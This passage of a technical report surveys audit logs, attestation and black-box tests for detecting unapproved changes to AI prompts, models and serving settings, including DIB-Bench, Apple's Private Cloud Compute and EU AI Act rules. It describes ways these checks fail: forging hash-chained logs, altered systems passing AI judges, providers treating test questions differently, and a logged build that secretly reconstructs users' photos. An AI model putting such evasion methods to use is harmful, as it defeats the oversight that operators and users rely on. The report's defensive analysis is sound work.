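Even a complete and accurate log does not show what caused a problem. If a prompt changed on Tuesday and complaints started on Wednesday, engineers still have to test whether the change caused the complaints.

### Designs for AI systems

Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI systems, but their designs record different things.

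#### Recording configuration edits

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) comes closest to describing a log of prompt changes. It proposes one log for the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents. Its entry types include ServingConfigChanged, for edits to prompts, sampling settings, tool configuration and feature flags, and RolloutChanged, for changes to who receives a new version. The log also records approvals, with the approver's reasons and any conditions, and waivers, which allow exceptions to the usual controls.

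One of their examples involves a bank much like the one in this report. A customer follows a chatbot's advice about a mortgage, and months later the bank finds that the mortgage was unsuitable. Investigators need to know which model and prompt were live at the time and who approved them. In many companies this information is spread over code repositories, configuration files and emails. With a single log, investigators could find every entry for that chatbot around the date of the advice.

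Because approvals and changes are in the same log, software can compare them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a strict version could require an approval before any completed deployment. A program searching the bank's log for prompt changes without an earlier approval would then find entry 5. Their design also lets organisations link their logs. A company that rents out a model could publish signed references to its own entries, with version numbers and hashes but no confidential details. The bank could then see in its own records that the provider had replaced the model.

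The working prototype is much weaker than the design. It writes entries to a file and links them with a plain SHA-256 chain, which has no secret key, and it doesn't send the links anywhere else. An administrator who can write to the file could therefore change "Nobody" to "Priya", recompute the later links and pass the prototype's own check. A plain chain can't confirm by itself that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it does. They recommend signatures and outside anchoring for stronger versions, and anchoring would solve the problem if an independent party kept the links.

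The prototype also records configuration changes only when a script calls the logging function. Its ready-made connections cover training runs, requests to the model and approvals that staff type in. Someone who edited a prompt without going through such a script would leave no entry.

#### Recording what an agent did

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder is a log for AI agents that carry out long series of actions. Each entry covers one action, such as a command or a database change, and records what the model proposed, which safety rule checked it, who approved it, what ran and what changed as a result. It also includes the version of the safety policy in force and hashes of the program and tools. An auditor could use the version and hashes to see that a setting changed between Tuesday and Wednesday, but not who changed it, why, or with whose approval.

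The recorder typically took about 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes for each. Every hundred events, it builds a tree and can publish the root on a blockchain. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing a root costs about $6.90 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. The bank changes its prompts so rarely that it could publish a root after every edit. The events in the main tests were synthetic, and the researchers designed the attacks themselves, so the 100% detection rate shows that the mechanism works as intended but not how the system would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

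*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw, a program that connects AI agents to tools and messaging services. PRISM checks an agent's inputs, tool calls and outgoing messages, and records security events in a hash chain with keyed codes and periodic anchors for later checks. Operators can change PRISM's rules through a dashboard that tracks revisions and can send entries to the program that writes the log. A separate monitor watches chosen files for changes. It would detect a manual edit to a rules file, but not a change to a prompt stored in a database.

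Li lets the agent keep running under PRISM's protection even if parts of the logging fail. This avoids an outage but may leave gaps in the log. He also assumes that nobody has taken over the whole machine. An attacker who had might also obtain the key for the codes.

#### Recording everything a computer does

Zhao and colleagues' Nitro records 68 kinds of request that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file, and it captures prompt edits and agent actions only through these requests. If an agent ran a command that deleted files, the recorded requests could help investigators reconstruct what happened, even if the agent's own log was missing. If an engineer changed a prompt in a text file, the log might show that the file had been opened for writing, but not which words had changed or whether anyone had approved the change.

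In the paper's artificial overload tests, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its entries, depending on the test. Nitro lost about 2% at most. An ordinary server would lose less, but an organisation that relies on such a log should still measure how many events go missing, because cryptography can't recover an entry that the system dropped.

The table shows how the designs treat a change to a prompt or a rule.

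| Design | What it mainly records | Edits to settings | How it resists someone who controls the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Stages in a model's life, with approvals | Separate entries, if a program sends them | Not at all in the prototype |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Each action by an agent | Only the version in force at each action | Publishes roots on a public blockchain |
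| Li | Security events around an agent | Through a dashboard, with a monitor for chosen files | Keyed codes and periodic anchors |
| Zhao and colleagues | Requests to the operating system | At most, as writes to a file | Replaces keys after every entry |

The bank could combine Ojewale and colleagues' entry types with Crosby and Wallach's tree and a few witnesses. Most of the work would be making sure that every way of changing a prompt, including the emergency path, creates an entry.

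## Detecting a changed deployment from its hashes or its answers: DIB-Bench, 2026

If someone alters the bank's chatbot without creating a log entry, the bank could still notice by comparing hashes of the components its servers are running with hashes of the approved ones, or by examining the chatbot's answers. In October 2026, Su and colleagues published DIB-Bench, an experiment that compared these two approaches. The name comes from "deployment-integrity blindness", their term for when a test passes a system that someone has altered.

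### The experiment

The researchers described each test system in a manifest with six entries:

- the model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens
- the system prompt
- the tool descriptions and the router that picks a tool
- the documents the system can look up and the rules for searching them
- the software libraries it runs on
- the post-processing code

The manifest held a hash for each entry. The researchers then altered one entry at a time, for example by swapping the model or adding an unauthorised instruction to the prompt.

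DIB-Bench gave the unaltered system and the six altered ones the same 120 invented tasks, such as answering a question from a short text, deciding whether a policy allowed a request, and refusing to reveal a secret. It ran the tasks three times with each of three pairs of models, where a pair was a declared model and the one that replaced it in the swap. That makes 7 × 120 × 9 = 7,560 scored answers.

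Three judges marked the answers: fixed rules, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5-nano. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge accepted and the percentage that came from a system whose hashes all matched.

| Altered component | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 | 0 |
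| System prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Tools | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Documents | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Software libraries | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Post-processing | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 | 0 |
| Average of the six | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 0 |

On average, the judges accepted between 88.6% and 94.1% of the answers from altered systems, while the hash check rejected every altered system. Su and colleagues stress that the most capable judge accepted the most altered answers. They explain that a more capable judge is better at recognising correct answers, which doesn't help it notice that the system has changed.

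The trend is less clear than it looks from the averages, because the two models also accepted more answers from the unaltered system than the fixed rules did. The gap in acceptance rates between unaltered and altered systems was 9.0 percentage points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. Qwen3-8B therefore did slightly better than the rules and GPT-5-nano did worst, but three judges are too few to establish a trend. The safer conclusion is that none of them could reliably tell an altered system from an unaltered one.

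Asking the judge to look for tampering didn't help. DIB-Bench told the judge, GPT-5-nano, to flag answers that seemed to come from a system departing from its declared policy. The judge flagged 54.0% of the answers from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt. Stricter rules lowered the acceptance rate for the altered system's answers to 73.1%, but they also rejected about one in seven answers from the unaltered system.

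### What the design decided in advance

The hash check was bound to get a perfect score because the researchers altered only components listed in the manifest, and any edit to a listed component changes its hash.

The judges, however, were poorly suited to the task, because they rated answers for quality and the researchers had chosen alterations that left most answers correct. Changing the software libraries left acceptance at 99.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as with no alteration, so the answers were apparently just as good. It seems unfair to count that as a failure of the judge. In one of the three pairs, the replacement model scored 100% under the fixed rules, compared with 92.8% for the declared model.

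Su and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and ran two kinds of validation test, with 120 answers in each, to measure what the hash check could detect. In one kind, they changed something that the manifest did not list. The hash check still passed the system when they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which altered 33.3% of the outputs. It also passed when they inserted an instruction through the chat template, the text that wraps each message in the format the model expects, which altered 77.5% of the outputs.

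In the other kind, they made a harmless change to something the manifest did list. They reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, and the system failed the hash check even though none of its decisions changed. A minor update to a software library had the same result.

A mismatch therefore shows the bank that a component has changed, and a person has to judge whether the change matters. The manifest helps by narrowing the search. In the main experiment, the mismatch was always on the altered component, whereas a drop in a test score could come from any of the six.

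### What a manifest should cover

The experiment's manifest omits the sampling settings, which the bank would need to record along with its classifier thresholds, its tool permissions and the rules that route customers between models. A change to anything the manifest leaves out can go unnoticed.

An entry containing only a hash of Grok's template file would have missed the instructions that other code added in July 2025. Su and colleagues recommend hashing the chat template and the resolved prompt, which is the text after the program has put its parts together.

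DIB-Bench also proposes that anyone who publishes test results for an AI system should publish the manifest with the score, list which components the manifest covers, and state how they obtained each hash. The operator's own word is the weakest source, since an intruder who controls the server can make it report the approved hashes whatever it is running. A record signed by the build system is stronger, and a manifest signed by the server's hardware is stronger still.

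### How much a sample of answers can reveal

Better judges and cleverer tests can't get around a mathematical limit on what answers reveal. Suppose a tester draws N questions at random, looks at the answers and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The tester's advantage is the chance of an alarm when the system is altered minus the chance of a false alarm when it is not. Su and colleagues prove that

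advantage ≤ N × ε

Here ε is the output shift averaged over the questions. The shift for one question is the share of probability that would have to move between possible answers to turn the old system's behaviour into the new one's. If ε is 0.0005, roughly one answer in 2,000 comes out differently.

With 200 questions, the advantage is at most 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1. A tester who accepts false alarms on 5% of unaltered systems can then catch at most 15% of altered ones. This limit holds for any judge because the answers usually contain no evidence of the change. The two systems can be modeled as giving identical answers except about once in 2,000 questions, so the chance that any of 200 answers differs is at most 10%.

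At 2,000 questions the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out, but 2,000 questions may still not be enough. If the altered system sometimes gives an answer that the original never gives, a tester who knows what to look for needs about 6,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the alteration only makes some ordinary answers slightly more common, the tester may need millions.

If ε is 0, the advantage is 0 whether there are 200 questions or a million. A hash check can still detect such a change without any questions, if the manifest lists the altered component.

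The value of ε depends on which questions the tester asks. A change to the refund rules may have an ε near 0 on general banking questions and a large ε on refund questions, so the bank does better by testing the subjects where a change would harm it most. Su and colleagues also found that a change can go undetected in tests and still cause harm in use.

The bound is proven mathematically, so it applies to systems of any size, but the measured percentages may not. The models had between 1.5 billion and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have, and the main tasks were synthetic. The experiments changed only one component at a time and assumed that nobody had forged the manifest.

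Some of the pattern held on public benchmarks. The unaltered system solved 27.7% of a set of school maths problems, and the altered ones solved 27.6%. On a test of agents doing multi-step banking tasks, swapping in a much smaller model cut the success rate from 43.8% to 25.0%. An operator would probably notice that drop, though the test had only 16 tasks.

### Detecting changes in a rented model

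If the bank rents its model, the provider holds any manifest. Some providers supply an identifier instead, such as OpenAI's system_fingerprint field, which OpenAI's documentation describes as identifying the configuration that produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values by repeatedly sending one fixed request to six OpenAI model names over two months.

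Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers under any name. This included names with a date, which customers tend to treat as frozen versions. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the value covers, so many of the differences may come from server hardware and not affect customers. New values appear too often to serve as a warning. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

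Outsiders can examine only the answers, but some services will also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model at one provider. Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in changing groups, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

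The researchers found 37 suspected changes. They describe contacting four providers, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details, so no provider has confirmed any of the changes. In laboratory tests, the method scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

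Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, did almost as well with text alone. They look for questions for which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0, such a question sometimes produces one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one word appears.

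The check asks five of these questions three times each. One question would be a poor test, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two words will give the same word all three times in a quarter of checks (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). It would do so on all five questions in only about one check in a thousand. In the laboratory, the method ranked altered models above unaltered ones about 90% of the time.

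The researchers also ran the check daily on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days. They counted only shifts that lasted at least four days and found eight. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts models. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use 800 short requests per check and add up the evidence from successive checks. They tested this by changing a model they hosted themselves. The first check after the change detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and weights stored with fewer bits. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

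The system also raised an alarm about a commercial endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so the alarm was correct, but the company had presumably not changed the model.

*You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that compares ordinary text collected from a service at different times and suggests that developers pool such samples in community-run observatories.

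### Detecting a substituted model

A reseller may supply a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detect this by asking the model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Different models favour different choices. Suppose the official service picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the reseller's service picks it in 12 of 50. If both ran the same model with the same settings, a difference this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

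The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the 250 answers with 5,000 collected earlier from a trusted source. Miao and colleagues tested this on 16 current models and all 240 substitutions of one for another, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. For the four models whose costs they examined, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

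That accuracy figure is a poor measure of false alarms, because it averages 15 substitutes with one honest case. Even if the auditor wrongly flagged the honest service 5% of the time, the average could be 99.7%. A bank that ran the audit every night with that error rate would get about 18 false alarms a year. It could repeat the audit before acting on an alarm, or add up evidence over time as Leshin and colleagues do.

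Model substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints at three such services, and 11 of them (45.83%) gave answers that matched a different model from the one on sale. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, this method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If those rates carry over, false alarms would account for less than one of the 11. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

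A service can differ from the official one even when its model is correctly identified. The first method correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, against 83.82% at the official service. The cause is unknown, but it could be a setting outside the weights, which a method for recognising models is not built to find. Similarly, Su and colleagues identified the right model out of three from its answers 76.7% of the time, but their method could not reveal a change to any of the other five components.

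### What outsiders cannot learn

Outsiders who see only a service's answers can learn that its behaviour has changed, roughly when, and sometimes which known model it now resembles. They can't learn who made the change or whether anyone approved it, and often they can't tell which component changed. Miao and colleagues found that overriding a service's settings could make it fail their test even when the model was unchanged.

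Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the auditor saw no difference on those questions during that period. The bound of N × ε applies to outsiders too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also discusses how a dishonest provider can interfere, either by recognising test questions and treating them differently or by mixing answers from the genuine model with answers from the substitute.

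*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one answer per question from the service, which should make the test harder to spot. But the auditor has to compare each answer with many from a trusted copy of the model, which the auditor can run only if the weights are public. Ristea and Mavroudis think outside tests can detect unintended changes, but that proving a model's identity is much harder when the provider is determined to hide a change. Signed evidence from the provider's hardware would be stronger, but the provider has to agree to supply it.

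The bank should run any such test on the rented model directly, without its own system prompt, because otherwise each approved edit to the prompt could set off the alarm. If the alarm persists, the bank can rerun its own tests on refunds and other costly subjects, and ask the provider what changed.

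## Publicly logged serving software: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already supplies signed evidence from hardware for one large AI service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Introduced in 2024, PCC handles the Apple Intelligence tasks that are too demanding for a phone or Mac. Apple designed it mainly for privacy, and wanted its devices to refuse to send personal data to any server whose software outsiders cannot inspect. The same mechanism creates a public record of each software build.

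### How a phone decides where to send a request

The phone first decides whether a request needs a server. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that proofreading a text stays on the device, while summarising one uses PCC. The software decides this without telling the user and has no setting that keeps everything local.

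When a request has to leave the phone, the process works like this, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*:

1. Apple has already entered the hashes of each production build in a public append-only log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the software that loads and signs a statement of the result. This attestation also vouches for the server's public key.
3. The phone asks for servers, and a load balancer offers a few that are probably free. The load balancer does not know who the user is.
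4. The phone checks that each server's certificate is valid and that the hashes in its statement match a release in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address.

If an Apple engineer started a server with unlogged software, phones would not encrypt any data to it. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg does a similar check inside the company, whereas in Apple's system the customer's device does it. But Apple also writes the phone's software. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that this software uses the published protocol, though it deviates in how it handles access tokens.

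Some newer features use several servers for one task. The first server checks the others' attestations, so the phone does not check every server itself.

### Which settings the signed statement covers

The attestation covers all the code on the server. Apple signs a list of the programs that may run, and nobody can add to it while the server is on. The servers also have no remote login, so an engineer can't log in to a running server during an outage and rewrite a program.

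Several parts of the serving configuration are outside that code. The phone's request contains the prompt, the model choice and the sampling settings. Dittmar and colleagues found that it also specifies an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a model to a task. After turning off two security features on a Mac, they could send their own requests. In a hiring-bias test, they changed the system prompt to force the model to choose between identical candidates, and the service answered. So, at least for requests of this kind, Apple could change the instructions by updating the phone's software, with no new entry in the server log.

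Other settings can change on the server. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the table of contents of Apple's PCC security guide. One chapter describes "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour after it has started. An appendix lists the programs that read such settings.

In its 2024 post, Apple committed to logging "all code running on PCC". The table applies that commitment to each kind of setting.

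| Setting | Where it comes from | Does a change need a new log entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and server programs | The build | Yes |
| Start-up configuration | The server's configuration parameters | The commitment names only code |
| Models and adapters | Files on the server, which the phone's request selects by name | The commitment names only code, and selecting a different file needs no entry |
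| System prompt and sampling settings | The phone's request | No |
| Safety filters | Code, a model file or a threshold, depending on the filter | Yes for code, otherwise as for models or running settings |
| Settings that change while the server runs | Runtime configuration | The commitment names only code |

Apple gives model files the same protection against alteration as code, so an intruder could not easily change the weights on a running server. This protection does not guarantee that each model Apple releases has a public log entry.

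Confidential computing uses hardware that isolates a program and signs statements about it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that the hashes describe the initial software and configuration. If the bank's chat server read its refund cap from a settings store after starting, someone could raise the cap from £50 to £500 without changing the hashes. The attested program could limit this risk by rejecting any cap above £50. Anyone inspecting the build could find that rule, and removing it would require a new build.

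### What outsiders have inspected

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing releases, checking the log's consistency, downloading the programs in each release and running them in a virtual server on a Mac. Researchers can modify and debug that copy, but they test it with demonstration models. Apple has also published the source code of some components. It offers rewards of up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack on users' requests and $100,000 for a way to run unattested code. Every listed reward category concerns access to data or control of a server, so an approved prompt that made the answers flattering or wrong would not qualify.

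Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot rebuild the released programs from source code and compare the results, so researchers must analyse the programs themselves, without the labels that would make this easier. The published source can also mislead. It includes a check of the signature on a token that shows the user may use PCC, but the live service still accepted requests after the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros. They concluded that the check seems to be inactive. They also used a "one-time" token between two and five times, and successfully combined tokens from two different devices, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the tokens belong together.

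These faults did not let anyone read other people's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid token. They matter here because a reader of the source code would have believed the signature check was running. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but left the checks as they were.

The researchers also could not determine from the log which model was answering. They ran standard tests from December 2025 to early March 2026, and Apple announced a new model in January. They repeated selected requests, compared the answers, and concluded that the model had not changed. Customers of an ordinary rented model have to rely on the same kind of evidence. On one test, the model scored below Apple's published figure when the researchers used the method Apple described in 2024. They thought differences in set-up were the most likely reason, but could not rule out that Apple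 had tested a slightly different model.

### The hardware maker and the log's readers

A phone has to trust whoever certifies the server's hardware. For the original service, that is Apple, which also writes the software and runs the servers. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for similar protection on ordinary server hardware, calls Apple's guarantees questionable for this reason. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, likewise warns that the guarantees to users are limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Someone with those keys could certify a fake server, which could then falsely report running any build in the log. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers reach a data centre. These measures help against tampering by suppliers or thieves, but less against Apple itself.

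The extension of PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026 partly answers the objection. It uses Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for any component that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a forger would need to defeat more than one. Apple alone still decides which software its devices trust. It also planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Using more vendors also adds hardware that can have flaws. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, describes a record of vulnerabilities in confidential computing that grows every year.

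Like the Certificate Transparency logs, Apple's log needs outside readers or witnesses to detect tampering. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* mentions an alternative in which the log is maintained by hardware-protected code that its operator cannot alter. Outsiders then don't need to check for tampering, but the log depends on the hardware too.

Outsiders may also have to wait to inspect the software, which Apple publishes within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related updates come out first. Until then, they have only a hash. A harmful build could cause damage and be withdrawn before anyone outside Apple had read it, although Apple could not later deny having released it. By comparison, the unapproved edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 was live for less than a day.

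### A logged build that keeps users' photos

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested whether a build can pass these checks and still misuse data. They studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photos to PCC, which must decrypt them to confirm that they came from a real iPhone camera and turn them into ordinary image files.

The researchers wrote their own small server programs instead of using Apple's servers. Both programs resized a photo and returned it to a client, which accepted a reply only if the server's signed hash was in a log. One program kept nothing. The other also ran a small neural network on the photo and saved some of the numbers that training would use to adjust the network. With both programs in the log, both passed every check over 27 photos and returned identical files. When the researchers removed the second program from the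 log, the client rejected it, so the check worked.

The saved numbers were enough to rebuild the picture. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel value x by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called the bias. Training works out how much a small change in each weight or in the bias would change the network's error. If the figure for the bias is d, the figure for each weight is d × x, so dividing the second by the first gives the pixel:

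x = (d × x) / d

For example, if d is 0.1 and three pixels have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the program saves 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Dividing the last three numbers by the first recovers the pixel values. The program did this for a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo, which with three colours is 12,288 numbers, or about 48 KB. The largest error in any pixel was 0.00000006. In the first set of tests, the dishonest server was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower, which a phone would be unlikely to detect.

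Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this, and their test leaves out some of PCC's defences. Apple's servers change their storage keys at every restart, and only approved kinds of record can leave them. Researchers could also find such code in a published build. But the key changes and record limits are software too, so someone has to read each release to confirm they are still there. The experiment had to assume that the log accepted the bad program, which is realistic because a log does not check whether the software it records is safe.

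### Two other designs

Google offers a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own chips. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor to validate the design and planned to add further attestation and transparency later. The review by NCC Group (2025), a security company, covered the source code of the server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' addresses, administrators' access, and a transparency log with a way of matching programs against it. Such an audit can go deeper than most outsiders could because the auditor can see private code, but it covers the system only at the time of the review, so users have to trust that later releases are as good.

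*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attestation for an agency that uses a model to help judge grant applications. This is closer to what the bank needs because the signed statement covers the prompt. The hardware attests to what it loaded, and a verifier compares this with a manifest of the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt. The system also records hashes of the application and the model's output, adds a trusted timestamp and writes everything to an append-only log. An applicant who disputes a score could get evidence that the agency used the approved prompt and did not alter the output afterwards, but this evidence would not show whether the rubric was fair.

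### Why frequent prompt edits fit badly

If the bank made its prompt part of an attested build, every edit would require a new build, a new log entry and a server restart to load the new version. This might be tolerable once a week, but not for an operator that changes its settings as often as Facebook or Cloudflare.

The log could easily hold an entry for every edit, but people could not read them all. If the bank made 40 edits a day and an outsider spent ten minutes on each, the reading would take nearly seven hours a day. Publishing the text would also show fraudsters the exact conditions under which the chatbot offers a refund.

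Experiments cause a different problem. Suppose the bank tests 20 versions of a prompt, each with its own entry in the log. The bank could then write a 21st version for one customer who is suing it, log it properly and serve it to nobody else. That customer's phone would find a valid entry. Apple tries to prevent this kind of targeting by hiding the user's identity from the system that picks servers, but a bank has to know who its customer is before it can discuss a payment. Allowing only one current version of each prompt would prevent the targeting, but it would also rule out experiments and staged rollouts. As a compromise, the bank could publish how many versions are live and what share of conversations each should get.

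The bank would do better to attest the program that loads the prompts, which changes rarely, and log each prompt separately. The program would refuse any prompt that lacked a signed approval or a log entry. If an intruder deleted that check, the program's hash would change and the bank's app would stop sending requests there. A website would be harder to protect. Apple noted in 2024 that browsers had no widely deployed way to confirm what software a service was running. If the bank rents its model, it also needs the provider to attest the servers that run it.

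### Logging the hash without the text

The bank could publish the hash of each prompt and keep the wording private. Outsiders would then know when the prompt changed. If each reply included the hash of the prompt that produced it, two customers could check whether the chatbot had used the same instructions for both. In a dispute over the missing payment check in April, a court could order the bank to hand over the prompt that was live that week, then hash it and compare the result with the log. If the bank handed over a more flattering version written after the complaint, its hash would not match.

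If such a log had covered the instructions Grok was using, it would also have shown when the May 2025 edit to its prompt began and ended. Anyone could then have checked any version of the text xAI released against the logged hash.

Outsiders still could not learn what an edit did. Correcting the opening hours would look the same to them as deleting the instruction to check payments, so they could not raise an alarm about a harmful prompt until customers noticed its effects. A burst of changes at 3 AM might lead them to ask questions, but it could equally come from an engineer fixing a fault.

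A plain hash also lets outsiders confirm a guess at the text. Someone with a leaked copy of the old prompt could find the new refund cap by changing "£50" to "£100", "£200" and so on until a hash matched. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, as it does for log entries, but it also stops journalists from confirming that a leaked prompt is genuine. Companies will probably prefer the secret value, and the public would then depend on a court or regulator to obtain it. The bank also has to keep every old text and its random value. If it loses the text or the value for 9 April, that day's entry proves only that the prompt changed.

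## What laws and standards require: the EU AI Act, NIST controls and the US broker-dealer record rule

A court can order the bank to hand over an old prompt, but the bank may not have kept it unless a rule required it to. Three sets of rules come close to requiring this. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies must apply it to most of their systems, and many companies choose to. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the business records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves.

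None of the three mentions system prompts, so a bank has to work out how each applies to them. The NIST column assumes a system graded "moderate" under NIST's scheme, the middle of three levels of possible harm.

| Question | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NIST SP 800-53, moderate level | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone approve a change to the settings? | The provider needs a procedure for modifications, but the Act does not specify a second person | Yes, for the types of change the organisation decides to control | No |
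| Must the firm log the change? | Only "relevant changes", in the technical documentation | Yes, for the same types | Only if the setting is itself a required record |
| Must the log resist alteration? | No explicit rule | Yes | Yes, through write-once storage or an audit trail |
| How long must the firm keep it? | At least six months for automatic logs, ten years for technical documentation | The organisation decides | Three or six years for most records |
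| Who may see it? | Authorities that give a reason | Authorised staff and the organisation's auditors | Securities regulators |

### The EU AI Act: logs of operation

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The EU postponed the duty to these dates in July 2026. Article 19 requires the provider (the bank, if it built the system for its own use) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

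Engineers have mostly understood Article 12 as a requirement to log what the system does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists the contents of typical logs as inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these logs are insufficient because many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system, for example over who should check an answer. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, adds records of the training data and of how the team produced the model, but neither list includes edits to a live prompt.

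The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include the system's version or settings.

Article 12 arguably covers prompt edits. It requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a "substantial modification" of the system, which is hard to do without recording changes. But the article's stated aim is to make the system's "functioning" traceable, so a provider could claim to comply by logging only the effects of an edit, such as a sudden rise in rejected loans, and not the edit itself.

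### When a prompt edit is a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition makes no exception for prompt edits, whatever their length.

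Suppose the bank's assistant now helps decide loan applications, which makes it high-risk, and staff make four edits to its prompt:

- They correct the opening hours. This is almost certainly not substantial.
- They delete "Send any application you would reject to a member of staff." This is probably substantial, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements.
- They add an instruction to recommend an interest rate. This may alter the intended purpose if the bank's documents describe only a tool for accepting or rejecting applications.
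- They replace "Be brief" with "Be thorough." Nobody can tell from the words. If the new instruction made the assistant less accurate, it could affect compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement.

The bank can therefore justify treating an edit as minor only if it has kept the old and new wording and some evidence of the edit's effect. It can also describe in its first assessment which parts of the prompt it expects to change and which tests every new version must pass, so that edits within those limits would be foreseen. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the bank carries out itself for a credit system. If the bank had bought the assistant from another company and then substantially modified it, the bank would take on the provider's duties.

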